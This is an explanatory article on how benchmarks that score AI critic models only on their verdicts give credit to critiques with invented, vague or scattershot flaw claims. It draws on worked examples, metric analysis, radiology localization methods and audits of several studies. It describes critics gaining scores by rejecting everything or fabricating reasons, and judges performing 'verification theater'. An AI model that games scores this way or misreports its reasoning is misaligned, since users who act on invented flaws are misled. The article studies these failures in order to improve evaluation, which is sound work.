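# Invented and scattershot flaw claims that earn credit when AI critics are scored only on their verdicts

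## What does a verdict-only score check, and how does a bad critique pass it?

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that looks for flaws in a piece of work, such as an answer to a question, a proof, a program or a scientific paper. Its written critique usually contains flaw claims, each asserting that something in the work is wrong, and a verdict on whether the work as a whole is right or wrong. Researchers who test critics have often scored only the verdict, comparing it with a label that records whether the work was correct, without reading the flaw claims. Under this verdict-only scoring, a critique that correctly judges an answer wrong can earn full credit even if its flaw claims are false, trivial or too vague to check.

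People need critics when they must judge answers that they cannot easily check. Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and raters can reward only what they recognise as good. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries, and people who had these critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The idea is that confirming a flaw somebody has already pointed out is much easier than finding it.

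Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the idea on real programming questions put to ChatGPT. The critic caught more planted bugs than their paid code reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on a typical review. They also ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second reviewer without critiques lowered the ratings of such answers that much only 6% of the time.

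When nobody has a reference answer to a question, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes accepting an answer if a set of critics fails to produce any valid critique of it within a fixed checking budget. As in the code reviews, the critics' claims must be correct, so that a person or program checking where a critic points finds a flaw there.

### Why benchmarks score the verdict

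A benchmark for critics needs a rule for telling good critiques from bad ones, and such a rule is hard to write for free text. Two reviewers can describe the same mistake in different words, at different lengths, quoting different lines, and both be right. *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to this lack of a single correct critique, and *CriticEval* (2024) likewise treats written critiques as harder to evaluate than numerical scores. Verdicts are much easier to score. In mathematics or programming, a benchmark can usually establish whether the answer under review is right by matching its final number or running tests, and a program then only has to compare the critic's one-word verdict with that result.

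*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of verdict-only scoring. Its benchmark contains about 3,000 model answers to school mathematics, programming and factual questions. The critic first analysed an answer for flaws and then judged whether it was correct, but the benchmark scored only the judgment. In one item, a customer buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, on a buy-one-get-one-free offer, with a $2 coupon. The answer under review charges for both packs and arrives at 75 cents a razor. The critic correctly notes that the second pack was free, works out 25 cents, and concludes "incorrect", but only that conclusion earned credit.

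Luo and colleagues defend scoring only the final judgment by calling it a proxy for the analysis. They cite earlier findings of a strong correlation between the accuracy of a model's intermediate reasoning and the accuracy of its final answer. But those findings concerned models solving problems, and the correlation may not hold for critiques. A numerical problem has many possible wrong answers, so a model with flawed reasoning seldom reaches the right one by luck. A critic chooses between only two verdicts, so it can easily call a wrong answer "wrong" through flawed reasoning and still receive full credit.

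*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024), the better-known benchmark in this style, came a few months later. Luo and colleagues had already used the same name, so "CriticBench" below refers to the later benchmark.

1. Lin and colleagues took questions from 15 existing datasets in mathematics, commonsense reasoning, symbolic reasoning, programming and algorithmic tasks.
2. Eight models of the GPT, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna families answered them. The team dropped answers without valid reasoning and sampled from the rest, which left 3,825.
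3. A program matched each answer against the reference. GPT-4 then assessed it as well, and people settled the disagreements. The result was a label, correct or wrong.
4. Each critic received a question and an answer, with an instruction to look for problems and to finish with one of two fixed verdicts, correct or wrong.
5. A script compared the verdicts with the labels and computed three numbers:

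precision = answers called wrong that are wrong ÷ all answers called wrong

recall = answers called wrong that are wrong ÷ all answers that are wrong

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a critic judges ten answers, five of them wrong. It calls six answers wrong and is right about four, so its precision is 4/6, its recall is 4/5, and its F1 is 0.73. The other two rejections are false alarms, correct answers that the critic calls wrong, and they lower its precision. Recall here is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects. Papers that treat "correct" as the positive class call this the true negative rate.

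A critic's score drops if it misses wrong answers, which lowers recall, or rejects good ones, which lowers precision. But no term in the three formulas depends on what the critique says about the answer. CriticBench uses the critique's text in a further stage, where the model has to correct the answer using its own critique. That stage has a separate accuracy score, which does not affect the critique score.

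CriticBench gives a critique credit for a correct verdict even when its reasoning is bad, but it holds the answers being critiqued to a stricter standard. One answer, to a question about two machines that make yo-yos, concludes that they need 120 minutes to make ten. It then picks option C, which is the correct option but reads 36 minutes. The matching program passed the answer, but GPT-4 and the human reviewer failed it, and its final label is "wrong".

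Lin and colleagues give several reasons for scoring only verdicts. Detailed grading criteria that suit one task may not suit another, and reliable human annotation is expensive. GPT-4 makes errors and has biases as a grader, and it could not be used to evaluate itself. They also argue that judging whether there is an error at all matters most in reasoning tasks, and they call for finer measures in future work. These were fair reasons in early 2024, when the alternative was often no benchmark.

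Both benchmarks are now dated. The best critic in CriticBench was GPT-4, with an F1 of about 86 out of 100, and models have changed a great deal since. *HALT* (2026) reuses CriticBench's labelled answers to test hallucination detectors. About 90% of the labels matched the judgments in its informal review. The disputed cases were mostly ambiguous questions and correct answers whose reasoning contains an error that is later corrected, so verdicts are sometimes scored against debatable labels.

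*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) still scores critiques of a final answer by their verdict, which it calls "directly verifiable", but it also reports scores for individual reasoning steps. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which differs from CriticBench's F1. Newer benchmarks have tended to test critics on parts of the answer. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies CriticBench as a test of whole samples and asks its own critics to identify the faulty sections.

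### Four critiques of one wrong answer

An invented example shows how much the verdict leaves out. A shop cuts the price of an $80 item by 25%, then by a further 10%, and adds 5% tax. Asked what the customer pays, a model answers in six steps.

1. 25% of $80 is $20.
2. The price is now $60.
3. 10% of $80 is $8.
4. The price is now $52.
5. 5% tax on $52 is $2.60.
6. The total is $54.60.

The real error, meaning the one that makes the answer wrong, is in step 3. The second cut applies to the reduced price of $60, so it is worth $6. That gives a price of $54, tax of $2.70 and a total of $56.70. Steps 4 to 6 do correct arithmetic on an amount that is already wrong. In a test set, either experts annotate the real error or the test's makers plant it.

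Four critics now review the solution.

| Critique | Flaw claims | Verdict | Verdict-only credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 3 takes 10% of the original $80, but the second cut applies to $60. | wrong | full |
| B | Step 1 gets the percentage wrong: 25% of $80 is $24. | wrong | full |
| C | The explanation could be clearer, and there may be an issue with rounding. | wrong | full |
| D | Steps 1, 3 and 5 take their percentages of the wrong amounts, so steps 2, 4 and 6 give wrong results too. | wrong | full |

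The label for this answer is "wrong", and all four verdicts match it. Each critique adds one to the numerator and one to the denominator of both precision and recall. If this were one of the four wrong answers the critic caught in the batch of ten above, swapping critique A for B, C or D would leave the F1 at 0.73.

Critique A makes a located claim, meaning that it points to a particular step and says what is wrong there. Critique B does too, but its claim is a hallucinated flaw, a problem that does not exist in the answer. The solution is correct that 25% of $80 is $20. B is as specific as A, so its form does not show that the flaw is invented. An invented flaw can even come with supporting working. In the debates on programming-contest problems that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) analyses, critics who objected to correct code traced the program's execution incorrectly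 and then reasoned from the bad trace.

Critique C contains two weaker sorts of complaint. The complaint that the explanation could be clearer is a nitpick, which may be true but is far too minor to make the answer wrong. The remark about rounding is a vague claim that nobody can settle, because it doesn't specify a step or a figure. Every amount in the solution is exact to the cent and nothing needs rounding, so a reader could have shown the claim to be false if it had specified a step.

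Critique D is scattershot. It makes many claims, and one happens to fit. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. They thought this unsurprising, because a longer list is more likely to include any particular issue, and also more likely to include a nitpick. Their rating form asked separately whether a critique named the known bug, whether it contained at least one nitpick, and whether it contained at least one "fake problem", their term for a hallucinated flaw.

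Claim precision and error recall show differences among the four critiques that the verdict does not. Claim precision is the share of a critic's flaw claims that are real, and error recall is the share of real errors that the critic names. A scores 1 on both. B and C score 0 on both, because each is a rejection for the wrong reason, meaning a correct "wrong" verdict whose critique does not name the real error. D has an error recall of 1 and a claim precision of 1/6. The amounts in steps 4, 5 and 6 are wrong, as D says, but D's objections to them don't count as real flaw claims because those errors follow from step 3 and fixing step 3 fixes them too. A more lenient reader might accept these objections.

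Claim precision is largely unrelated to the precision in CriticBench's formula, which counts whole answers. A critic that wrote only critiques like D, and only about wrong answers, would have perfect precision on CriticBench.

A bad critique can also pass when the answer is correct. The critic may object to one step of a sound solution but still call the solution correct, so the verdict matches the label. Tang and colleagues listed this failure, along with rejection for the wrong reason, among those graduate students were to look for when auditing critiques made with CriticBench's own prompts. The students found many flawed critiques that had earned credit.

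Saunders and colleagues had separated the two abilities before either benchmark existed. They used "critiqueability" for whether an answer contains any flaw, and "helpfulness" for whether a given critique points out a legitimate one. Verdict-only scoring tests the first but reports the result as skill at critique. This matters because the two abilities don't always go together. In their experiments, models' skill at writing critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their skill at telling good answers from bad as the models grew. They took this to mean that even large models may detect flaws that their critiques don't mention.

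McAleese and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They trained a classifier to judge whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the classifier was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the planted bug around 54% of the time. A verdict's correctness is therefore uncertain evidence of whether the individual flaw claims are correct.

### What a reader does with each critique

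Some uses of a critic require only its verdict. Luo and colleagues used a critic as a filter. A model answers the same mathematics problem many times, the critic discards the answers it judges incorrect, and the most common remaining answer becomes the final one. With PaLM 2 as both solver and critic, this raised accuracy on their school mathematics set from 91.3% to 92.7%. Nobody reads the critiques here, so an invented reason does no harm, and a verdict-only score measures roughly what matters.

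The critiques are not equally useful to someone who has to repair the answer. With critique A, they can replace $8 with $6, carry the change through, and get the correct total of $56.70 within a minute. Following critique B makes the answer worse. If the first cut is $24, the price falls to $56, then to $48 with step 3 unchanged, and the total with tax is $50.40. That is $6.30 too low, compared with $2.10 for the original answer. Critique C gives them nothing to change except the wording. Critique D includes the right repair, but the reader has to check each step to find it, and a reader who is able and willing to do that has little need for a critic.

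Trusting a critic is harder still outside a benchmark, where there is no label. A person consults a critic because she does not know whether the answer is right, so she can test only the critique's claims. McAleese and colleagues warn that hallucinated bugs could mislead people into mistakes that they might otherwise have avoided. The person might believe an invented flaw and throw out a good answer. Less obviously, an invented flaw can lead her to accept a bad one. In the price example, suppose she receives critique B and sensibly checks step 1. She finds that 25% of $80 is $20, decides that the critic has blundered, and accepts the wrong answer of $54.60, even though the critique's verdict was correct and would have earned full marks on the benchmark.

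## How high can a critic score without finding the error?

All four critiques of the shop's price earned full credit, but they concerned a single wrong answer. A benchmark also contains correct answers, and a critic that rejects those loses precision. This lowers the score of a critic that rejects everything, though by less than one might expect. A critic that can solve the problems itself can avoid this loss and get a perfect score without naming any errors.

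### Rejecting everything

Let p be the share of a benchmark's answers that are wrong. A critic that rejects every answer catches all the wrong ones, so its recall is 1. A share p of its rejections are right, so its precision is p. The F1 formula then gives:

F1 = 2 × p × 1 ÷ (p + 1) = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

A critic that calls every answer wrong, without reading any of them, gets an F1 score of 0.67 if half the answers are wrong and 0.89 if 80% are.

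If a share p of the answers are wrong, a critic that rejects a random share r of them all has precision p and recall r, so its F1 is 2pr ÷ (p + r). F1 rises with r, so a coin flip (r = 0.5) is a lenient baseline. In CriticBench, 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so a coin flip scores 50.80 out of 100, the same score Lin and colleagues give for random guessing. Rejecting every answer scores 68.1. Lin and colleagues tested 15 models with worked examples in the prompt. Eight scored higher than a coin flip, but only GPT-4, at 86.04, scored higher than 68.1. The next best, Mixtral-8×7b, scored 63.98.

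The other seven may still have had some skill, because F1 can rank a critic whose rejections are all right below one that rejects every answer without reading it. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and a cautious critic rejects 45% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Its F1 is 0.62, while rejecting everything scores 0.67.

Lin and colleagues chose F1 partly to guard against an uneven mix of right and wrong answers. But Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 is sensitive to that mix, and to which class counts as positive. They recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between language models used as judges. For a critic, this is the average of the share of wrong answers it rejects and the share of correct answers it accepts. A critic that rejects everything gets (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A critic that rejects at random at any rate r also gets 0.5,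 whatever the mix of right and wrong answers, because it rejects a share r of the wrong answers and accepts a share 1 − r of the correct ones.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* reports the harmonic mean of the same two shares as its F1. This mean penalizes one-sided critics more heavily, because it is 0 whenever either share is 0.

| What the critic does | F1, half wrong | F1, 80% wrong | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
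|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rejects everything | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Solves each problem correctly, rejects answers that differ, invents the fault | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Solving the problem and inventing the fault

The critic in the last row of the table reaches a correct and well-founded verdict, but invents the reason it gives. It solves the shop problem itself and gets $56.70, so the answer under review, $54.60, must be wrong. But instead of tracing the difference to step 3, it claims in its critique that 25% of $80 is $24.

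A critic that compares each answer with its own correct solution accepts every correct answer, so counting false alarms won't expose it as it would a critic that rejects indiscriminately. Its verdicts are identical to those of a critic that names every real error, so no score computed from verdicts and labels can tell the two apart.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models can judge answers this way. Critics saw a geometry problem and a proposed numerical answer but not the reasoning behind it, so they could not name a faulty step and had little choice but to solve the problem again. In 125 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer the better verdict 85 times and gave both answers the same verdict 26 times. Counting ties as half, it scored 78.4%, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

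About a fifth of the critic's high-confidence rejections were of correct answers, though. A real critic that relies on its own solution will reject correct answers when that solution is wrong. These false alarms reveal its mistakes in solving the problem, but not whether it invents its reasons for rejecting an answer.

### Correcting for guesses

If a critic rejects 70% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones, some of its successes are probably luck. A simple model gives an estimate of how many. Suppose the critic detects a share d of the wrong answers and always rejects those. It has no information about the other wrong answers, and rejects them as often as it rejects correct ones, 40% of the time. Then:

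0.7 = d + (1 − d) × 0.4

This gives d = 0.5. Out of 100 wrong answers, the critic detects 50 and rejects another 20 by guessing, so 20 of its 70 credited rejections are luck. In general, if h is the rejection rate on wrong answers and f is the false-alarm rate:

d = (h − f) ÷ (1 − f)

The model is based on the assumption that the critic is as likely to reject a correct answer as a wrong answer it hasn't detected. That may be false in either direction, and the two observed rates can't show whether it is. If wrong answers tend to be muddled, the critic might reject 60% of the undetected ones on general impression, and d would be 0.25. If the undetected ones are unusually persuasive and the critic rejects 20% of them, d would be about 0.63.

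Even when the assumption holds, d measures how often the critic detects that something is wrong, not how often it can identify the error. The critic that solves every problem and invents the fault has h = 1 and f = 0, so d = 1.

The formula is also misleading when h is exactly 1, because d is then 1 for any false-alarm rate below 1. A critic that rejected every wrong answer and all but one of the correct ones would appear to have detected every error.

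### When a right answer deserves rejection

Balanced accuracy and the guessing correction both rely on an accurate false-alarm rate. Benchmarks usually count a false alarm when a critic rejects a solution whose final answer is correct. But a solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning, so the critic may be right to reject it.

Yue and Qu also examined this with a critic that had access to the reasoning. A small language model fine-tuned on geometry had written 16 solutions to each of several hard problems. For 195 problems where at least one solution reached the right number, the researchers picked one solution with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 reviewed each solution separately. It received the problem and a written description of the facts given in the diagram, but not the correct answer. The researchers instructed it to check each step rather than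 solve the problem again, label the solution supported, refuted or uncertain, and identify the first invalid step of any solution it refuted.

The critic refuted all 195 solutions with wrong answers. It also refuted 181 of the 195 with right answers, supported 12 and was uncertain about two.

Scored against the final answers, the critic appears to reject almost everything. Its false-alarm rate is 93%. Its balanced accuracy is 0.54 and its F1 is 0.68, barely above the 0.5 and 0.67 a critic would get by refuting everything. The guessing correction still gives d = 1, because the critic missed no wrong answers. If it had missed seven, d would have been 0.5.

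Human reviewers then checked 20 of the critic's verdicts on right-answer solutions and agreed with every one. The sample included all 12 solutions the critic had supported and eight drawn at random from those it had refuted with high confidence. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have counted those eight correct refutations as false alarms. Among all the solutions the critic refuted, the most common faults were invented geometric relations, such as lines assumed to be parallel, and theorems applied before the solution had established their conditions.

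Eight refutations are a small sample. By the method Yue and Qu use for their own intervals, eight agreements out of eight are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 68%. They also report that about 12% of the refutations depended on details of the diagram that the written description did not settle, so the critic may have been too strict in those cases. A second model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 33 of the 34 verdicts it reviewed. These checks make it likely that most of the 181 refutations were sound, but they don't give a reliable error rate for the critic.

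The reviewers also did not test whether the critic had identified the correct first invalid step, so their agreement supports its verdicts but leaves its reasons largely unchecked.

The 93% figure comes from a weak solver working on hard problems, and other benchmarks will have fewer right answers with broken reasoning. CriticBench relabelled the cases it found, such as the yo-yo answer. Without such relabelling, final-answer labels measure false alarms poorly. A strict, careful critic can then get the same scores as one that rejects nearly everything, and someone has to read the flaw claims to tell them apart.

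### Buying a match with a longer list

A critic can also get lucky when the grader reads its claims, but in a different way. Suppose the grader gives credit if any claim points to the step that contains the real error. A critic that doesn't know where the error is can then improve its chances by objecting to more steps.

If a solution has n steps and one error, a critic that picks k different steps at random hits the error with probability k/n. In the six-step shop solution:

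| Steps the critic objects to | Chance of including the real error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 100% |

Expected claim precision stays at 17%, or about one correct claim in six, however many claims the critic makes. Error recall rises with the number of claims, so long lists will score better on a benchmark that reports only error recall.

Critics don't always choose from a numbered set of steps. If each claim independently has a chance q of matching the real error, all k claims miss with probability (1 − q)^k, so:

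chance of at least one match = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1/6, three claims give 42% and six give 67%. These figures are lower than the table's because independent guesses can land on the same step twice. It takes 13 claims to pass 90%.

Independence is a strong assumption. A critic that misreads the question may make ten claims that all follow from the misreading, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. In such cases, the formula overstates the benefit of a long list.

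The odds also depend on how many errors there are and how closely the grader requires a claim to match one. If two of six steps are faulty, a critic objecting to three steps at random hits at least one error 80% of the time. If the grader accepts claims that are one step off, a critic can guarantee a match in any six-step solution with an error by objecting only to steps 2 and 5, because those two claims cover all six steps.

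A critic may name the correct step without finding the error. A critique of the shop solution could point to step 3, where the real error is, but describe an invented flaw by claiming that 10% of $80 is $9. A grader has to check what the critic says about the step as well as which step it names.

### How radiology handled the wrong spot

Researchers who study how people read X-rays ran into this problem half a century ago. In a standard test, a reader looks at a series of images and rates how confident she is that each one contains an abnormality. The researchers choose a threshold, count every rating above it as a "positive" call, and record the share of abnormal images and the share of normal images that she called positive. Plotting these two shares against each other for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1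 for perfect performance.

The curve does not reflect where the reader thinks the abnormality is. She might miss a tumour in one part of an image, mistake normal tissue elsewhere for a tumour, and call the image positive. The analysis would record a success despite her two mistakes. Chakraborty's online textbook calls this being "right for the wrong reason" in *Chapter 24 The FROC paradigm*. Scoring this way is unfair, and it also adds noise to the measurements, so researchers need more images to show that one reader is better than another.

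In *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images* (1975), Starr and colleagues noted that if a reader must give the correct location to earn credit, her true-positive rate can change while her false-positive rate stays the same. They also proposed a model that uses an ordinary ROC curve to predict performance on detection and localization together, and reported that an experiment confirmed it.

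The same group extended the idea to images with several signals. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1975), in *Observer Performance in Detecting Multiple Radiographic Signals*, treated an image as many small regions that the reader examines independently. If an image contains two signals, a reader who reports two may have found both, or may have missed both and falsely detected two others. Six observers, three of them radiologists, looked for tiny plastic beads in radiographs, and their results broadly followed the model's predictions.

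The approach used in the radiology models may not work for predicting a language model's error recall from its verdicts. It works in radiology because the reader reaches her overall call by looking at places in the image. A critic can reach its verdict by solving the problem again, without examining any step of the answer, so its verdict may not be linked to the error's location.

The work on location led to localization ROC, or LROC, in which the reader rates the whole image and marks the single most suspicious place, even on images she thinks are normal. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* (2026) gives the current rule, which counts a true positive only if the reader detects the signal and places it within an acceptable distance of its real position. Under a rule like this, critique A of the shop problem would earn credit and critique B would not.

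One mark is too few when an image may contain several abnormalities. Free-response ROC (FROC) lets the reader mark any number of places and rate each one. Bunch and colleagues brought the method to radiology in 1977, borrowing it from experiments in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone. According to Chakraborty's chapter, they drilled 10 to 20 small holes in each of several Teflon sheets and X-rayed the sheets behind a plastic block that made the holes hard to see. They told observers that a sheet could have 0 to 30 holes. A mark counted as correct if it fell within about a millimetre of a hole.

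An FROC curve plots two quantities as the confidence threshold changes:

lesion localization fraction = correct marks ÷ all real lesions

non-lesion localization fraction = incorrect marks ÷ all images

The lesion localization fraction corresponds to a critic's error recall. The other quantity corresponds to the number of wrong flaw claims per answer, and it has no upper limit. On the shop problem, critiques A and D would both have a localization fraction of 1, but D's five incorrect marks would distinguish it from A, which has none. Critique B would have a fraction of 0 with one incorrect mark. FROC and its successors are still used to test medical software, according to *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025).

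Radiologists still have to decide how close a mark must be to count. For a round lesion 10 mm across, Chakraborty suggests accepting marks within 10 mm of its centre, but he advises against rigid definitions and would have an independent radiologist settle doubtful cases. This decision is harder for critiques because a grader has to compare wording instead of measuring a distance.

A wrong location does not prove that the reader was guessing, either. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, readers saw some images of dense breasts for only a quarter of a second. When they correctly detected a mass, they marked the right location only about 11% of the time. When the researchers accepted marks in a larger area, the figure rose to about 20%, against 9% expected by chance. These readers could often tell that an image was abnormal with only a rough idea of where the mass was. Saunders and colleagues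 suspected something similar of large language models.

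## How often do critics reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason?

Counting rejections for the wrong reason means reading critiques one by one, and few researchers have done it. Tang and colleagues did it for 100 problems that CriticBench draws from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, critiqued CriticBench's solutions to these problems using the benchmark's own prompts. Graduate students in science and engineering then judged each critique after studying the problem and comparing the solution under review with a reference solution.

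| Critic's verdict | Good critiques | Low-quality critiques | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the label | 55.3% | 26.0% | 81.3% |
| Did not match | 14.6% | 4.1% | 18.7% |
| Either | 69.9% | 30.1% | 100% |

CriticBench's rule credits the 81.3% of critiques whose verdicts matched. Low-quality critiques with matching verdicts make up 26.0% of all critiques, so 32% of the credited critiques were low quality. The paper's introduction says that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high-quality, but the figure from the table is 86% (26.0 ÷ 30.1). The 30% is the share of all critiques that were low quality.

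The students judged a small sample of critiques. The smallest total that produces the four published percentages is 123, split 68, 18, 32 and 5, though the paper doesn't state these counts. If this inference is right, 32 of the 100 credited critiques were bad, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 42%.

The 32% covers acceptances as well as rejections, so it also isn't the share of rejections made for the wrong reason. The students rated a critique low quality if it rejected a wrong answer without identifying the true error, or if it accepted a right answer but alleged an error in one of the steps. Tang and colleagues report only the combined figure, 26.0%. Suppose half of the 100 credited verdicts were rejections. The 32 low-quality critiques could then all be rejections, which would mean 64% of rejections were made for the wrong reason, or none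 of them could be.

The students tested critiques with a wrong verdict only for self-contradiction. If a critique called a wrong answer correct but had pointed out an error along the way, they marked it as low quality. By the wording of that test, a critique that missed the error and approved every step would count as high quality, so the 14.6% shouldn't be read as the share of good critiques that CriticBench unfairly marks down.

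The audit therefore shows that one model often earned credit for bad critiques on one kind of problem. Tang and colleagues responded by building a benchmark that scores the correction a critic produces. Estimating how often critics reject for the wrong reason also requires a record of the real error in each item and a separate count for rejections.

### Blaming the wrong line of code

When developers fix a security vulnerability, their change to the code and their discussion of it show what was wrong. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such fixes to test whether language models that label code vulnerable can correctly identify why.

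1. They collected published vulnerabilities from open-source projects. GPT-5 combined the official description, the repair and the developers' discussion of each one into a short account of its root cause.
2. For 100 of these, two researchers worked out the cause themselves without seeing GPT-5's account. They agreed with it every time. The team settled another 14 unclear cases by hand.
3. Ten models reviewed these 114 pieces of code before and after the repair, which makes 228 samples. Each model gave a verdict and stated a root cause. The team ran everything twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that named the type of vulnerability to look for.
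4. GPT-5 compared each stated cause with the recorded one. It accepted differences in wording and detail. It recorded a mismatch if the model blamed a different cause, pointed to the wrong variable, function or check, left out an essential causal link, or offered only a generic explanation.

By this test, 30.3% of correct verdicts rested on flawed reasoning. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 kinds, and the most common were misreading the code and faulty logic.

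In one of their examples, a function copies a network address using strncpy, a standard C routine, and that call can read past the end of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a later call to a different routine, sprintf, and described the use of strncpy as good practice. A developer who trusted this report would rewrite the harmless line and leave the vulnerability in place. The report does more damage than critique B of the shop problem, which did not defend step 3.

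Errors by the GPT-5 grader probably don't explain the result. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and found that it got about 9% of the mismatches and 1.5% of the matches wrong. If those rates hold among correct verdicts, correcting for them lowers the 30.3% only to about 29%.

The 30.3% figure may be a share of all correct verdicts, including those on repaired code. If so, the share among correct rejections must be higher, because the scoring scheme checks a model's stated cause only when the model calls the code vulnerable, and accepts a correct "not vulnerable" without checking the reasoning. The figure may also be too high, because real code can contain more than one flaw, and a model that found a genuine vulnerability other than the recorded one would get a mismatch. Checking the mismatched claims against the code would show how often that happened.

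The ten models also range from Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-3.5, which were weak or old when the paper came out, to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so their average doesn't describe any one of them. None of the ten is a leading model today.

*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) found far fewer bad explanations on the same task. Human raters scored models' explanations for correctness and comprehensiveness, with 2 as the top mark. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a zero for correctness in 1.2% of ratings, GPT-5 Mini in 6.1% and GPT-4.1 Mini in 6.8%.

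Newer models may explain some of the gap between these figures and 30.3%, but the two standards also differ. Lu and colleagues count an explanation that leaves out an essential causal link as a mismatch, whereas a rater scoring from 0 to 2 might give it partial credit. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which averaged 1.95 for correctness, averaged only 1.81 for comprehensiveness, because it sometimes identified the vulnerability without coherently explaining how an attacker could exploit it or how to fix it.

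The same paper offers some support for using the verdict as a proxy for the quality of the critique. Models that were worse at detecting vulnerabilities were also worse at explaining them, and the paper concludes that explanation quality largely reflects detection quality. That may hold for ranking models, but the comparison covers only four, and a ranking doesn't show whether the reason behind a particular correct verdict is sound.

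### Weaker models give worse reasons

Earlier work also found a link between a model's strength and the quality of its reasons. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) built the ReaLMistake benchmark from 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The responses came from three tasks: writing a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, checking each part of a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question can be answered. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the errors.

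The team tested 12 models as critics and then read explanations from five of them: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three open models with relatively good verdict scores. For each task they took 20 responses by GPT-4. They classified the reasoning behind each correct verdict as correct, wrong, absent, or insufficient, meaning that it skipped some of the requirements.

The open models often gave wrong reasoning for correct verdicts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better but still made mistakes, especially on the mathematics problems. With 20 cases per task, one explanation changes a model's share by five percentage points, so only large differences between models are informative. As in the RealCritic audit, the explanations for correct verdicts include those for error-free responses.

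No one could have spotted this from the verdict scores, because a critic can get a high F1 by rejecting often. On the claim-checking task, when the 12 models reviewed GPT-4's responses, Llama 2 70B had the highest F1, at 69.9, although its rejections were right no more often than random ones would have been. GPT-4's rejections were right 95% of the time, but it made so few that its F1 was 20.8.

Kamoi and colleagues also found that listing the "error" option before the "no error" option in the prompt raised the rejection rate on wrong responses. Across models and tasks, the average increase was 16% with one wording of the question and 27% with another. The order of the options is unrelated to whether the response is wrong, so at least some of these extra correct rejections can't have come from finding the real error. The effect varied a great deal between models and was very small for the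 strong ones.

These models are now outdated, so the results are weak evidence about current critics. But the results do suggest why any single figure for how often critics reject an answer for the wrong reason will depend heavily on which model the researchers chose.

### Lucky rejections

In the more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model proposes an answer, a critic of the same strength agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The researchers varied how much of the exchange the judge could read. They used programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a solver works out the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another.

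They then had Claude Opus review transcripts of the judges' decisions and record, on a fixed questionnaire, whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program, building a counterexample, or solving the problem and comparing answers. For each judge and format, the table gives the share of correct verdicts that the judge had checked in this way, counting acceptances and rejections together.

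| Judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and proposer's defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | grid puzzles | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | grid puzzles | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | programming | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

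The first three judges checked most of their correct verdicts in every format, but the other two checked far fewer once a critic had spoken. For Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, the reviewer also looked at correct rejections separately. Depending on the format, it called 30% to 75% of them "lucky", which in this study means the judge reached them without the work that would justify them.

The reviewer didn't treat every apparent check as a real one. One program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program refused only totals below n. When Qwen3.5-35B saw only the answer, without the debate, it worked through the sample inputs, went through a list of properties and wrongly approved the program. The reviewer called this "verification theater". In the full debate, a critic pointed out the true minimum. The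 judge then tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, found that the resulting tree had a total of 5, and rejected the program, correctly and for the right reason.

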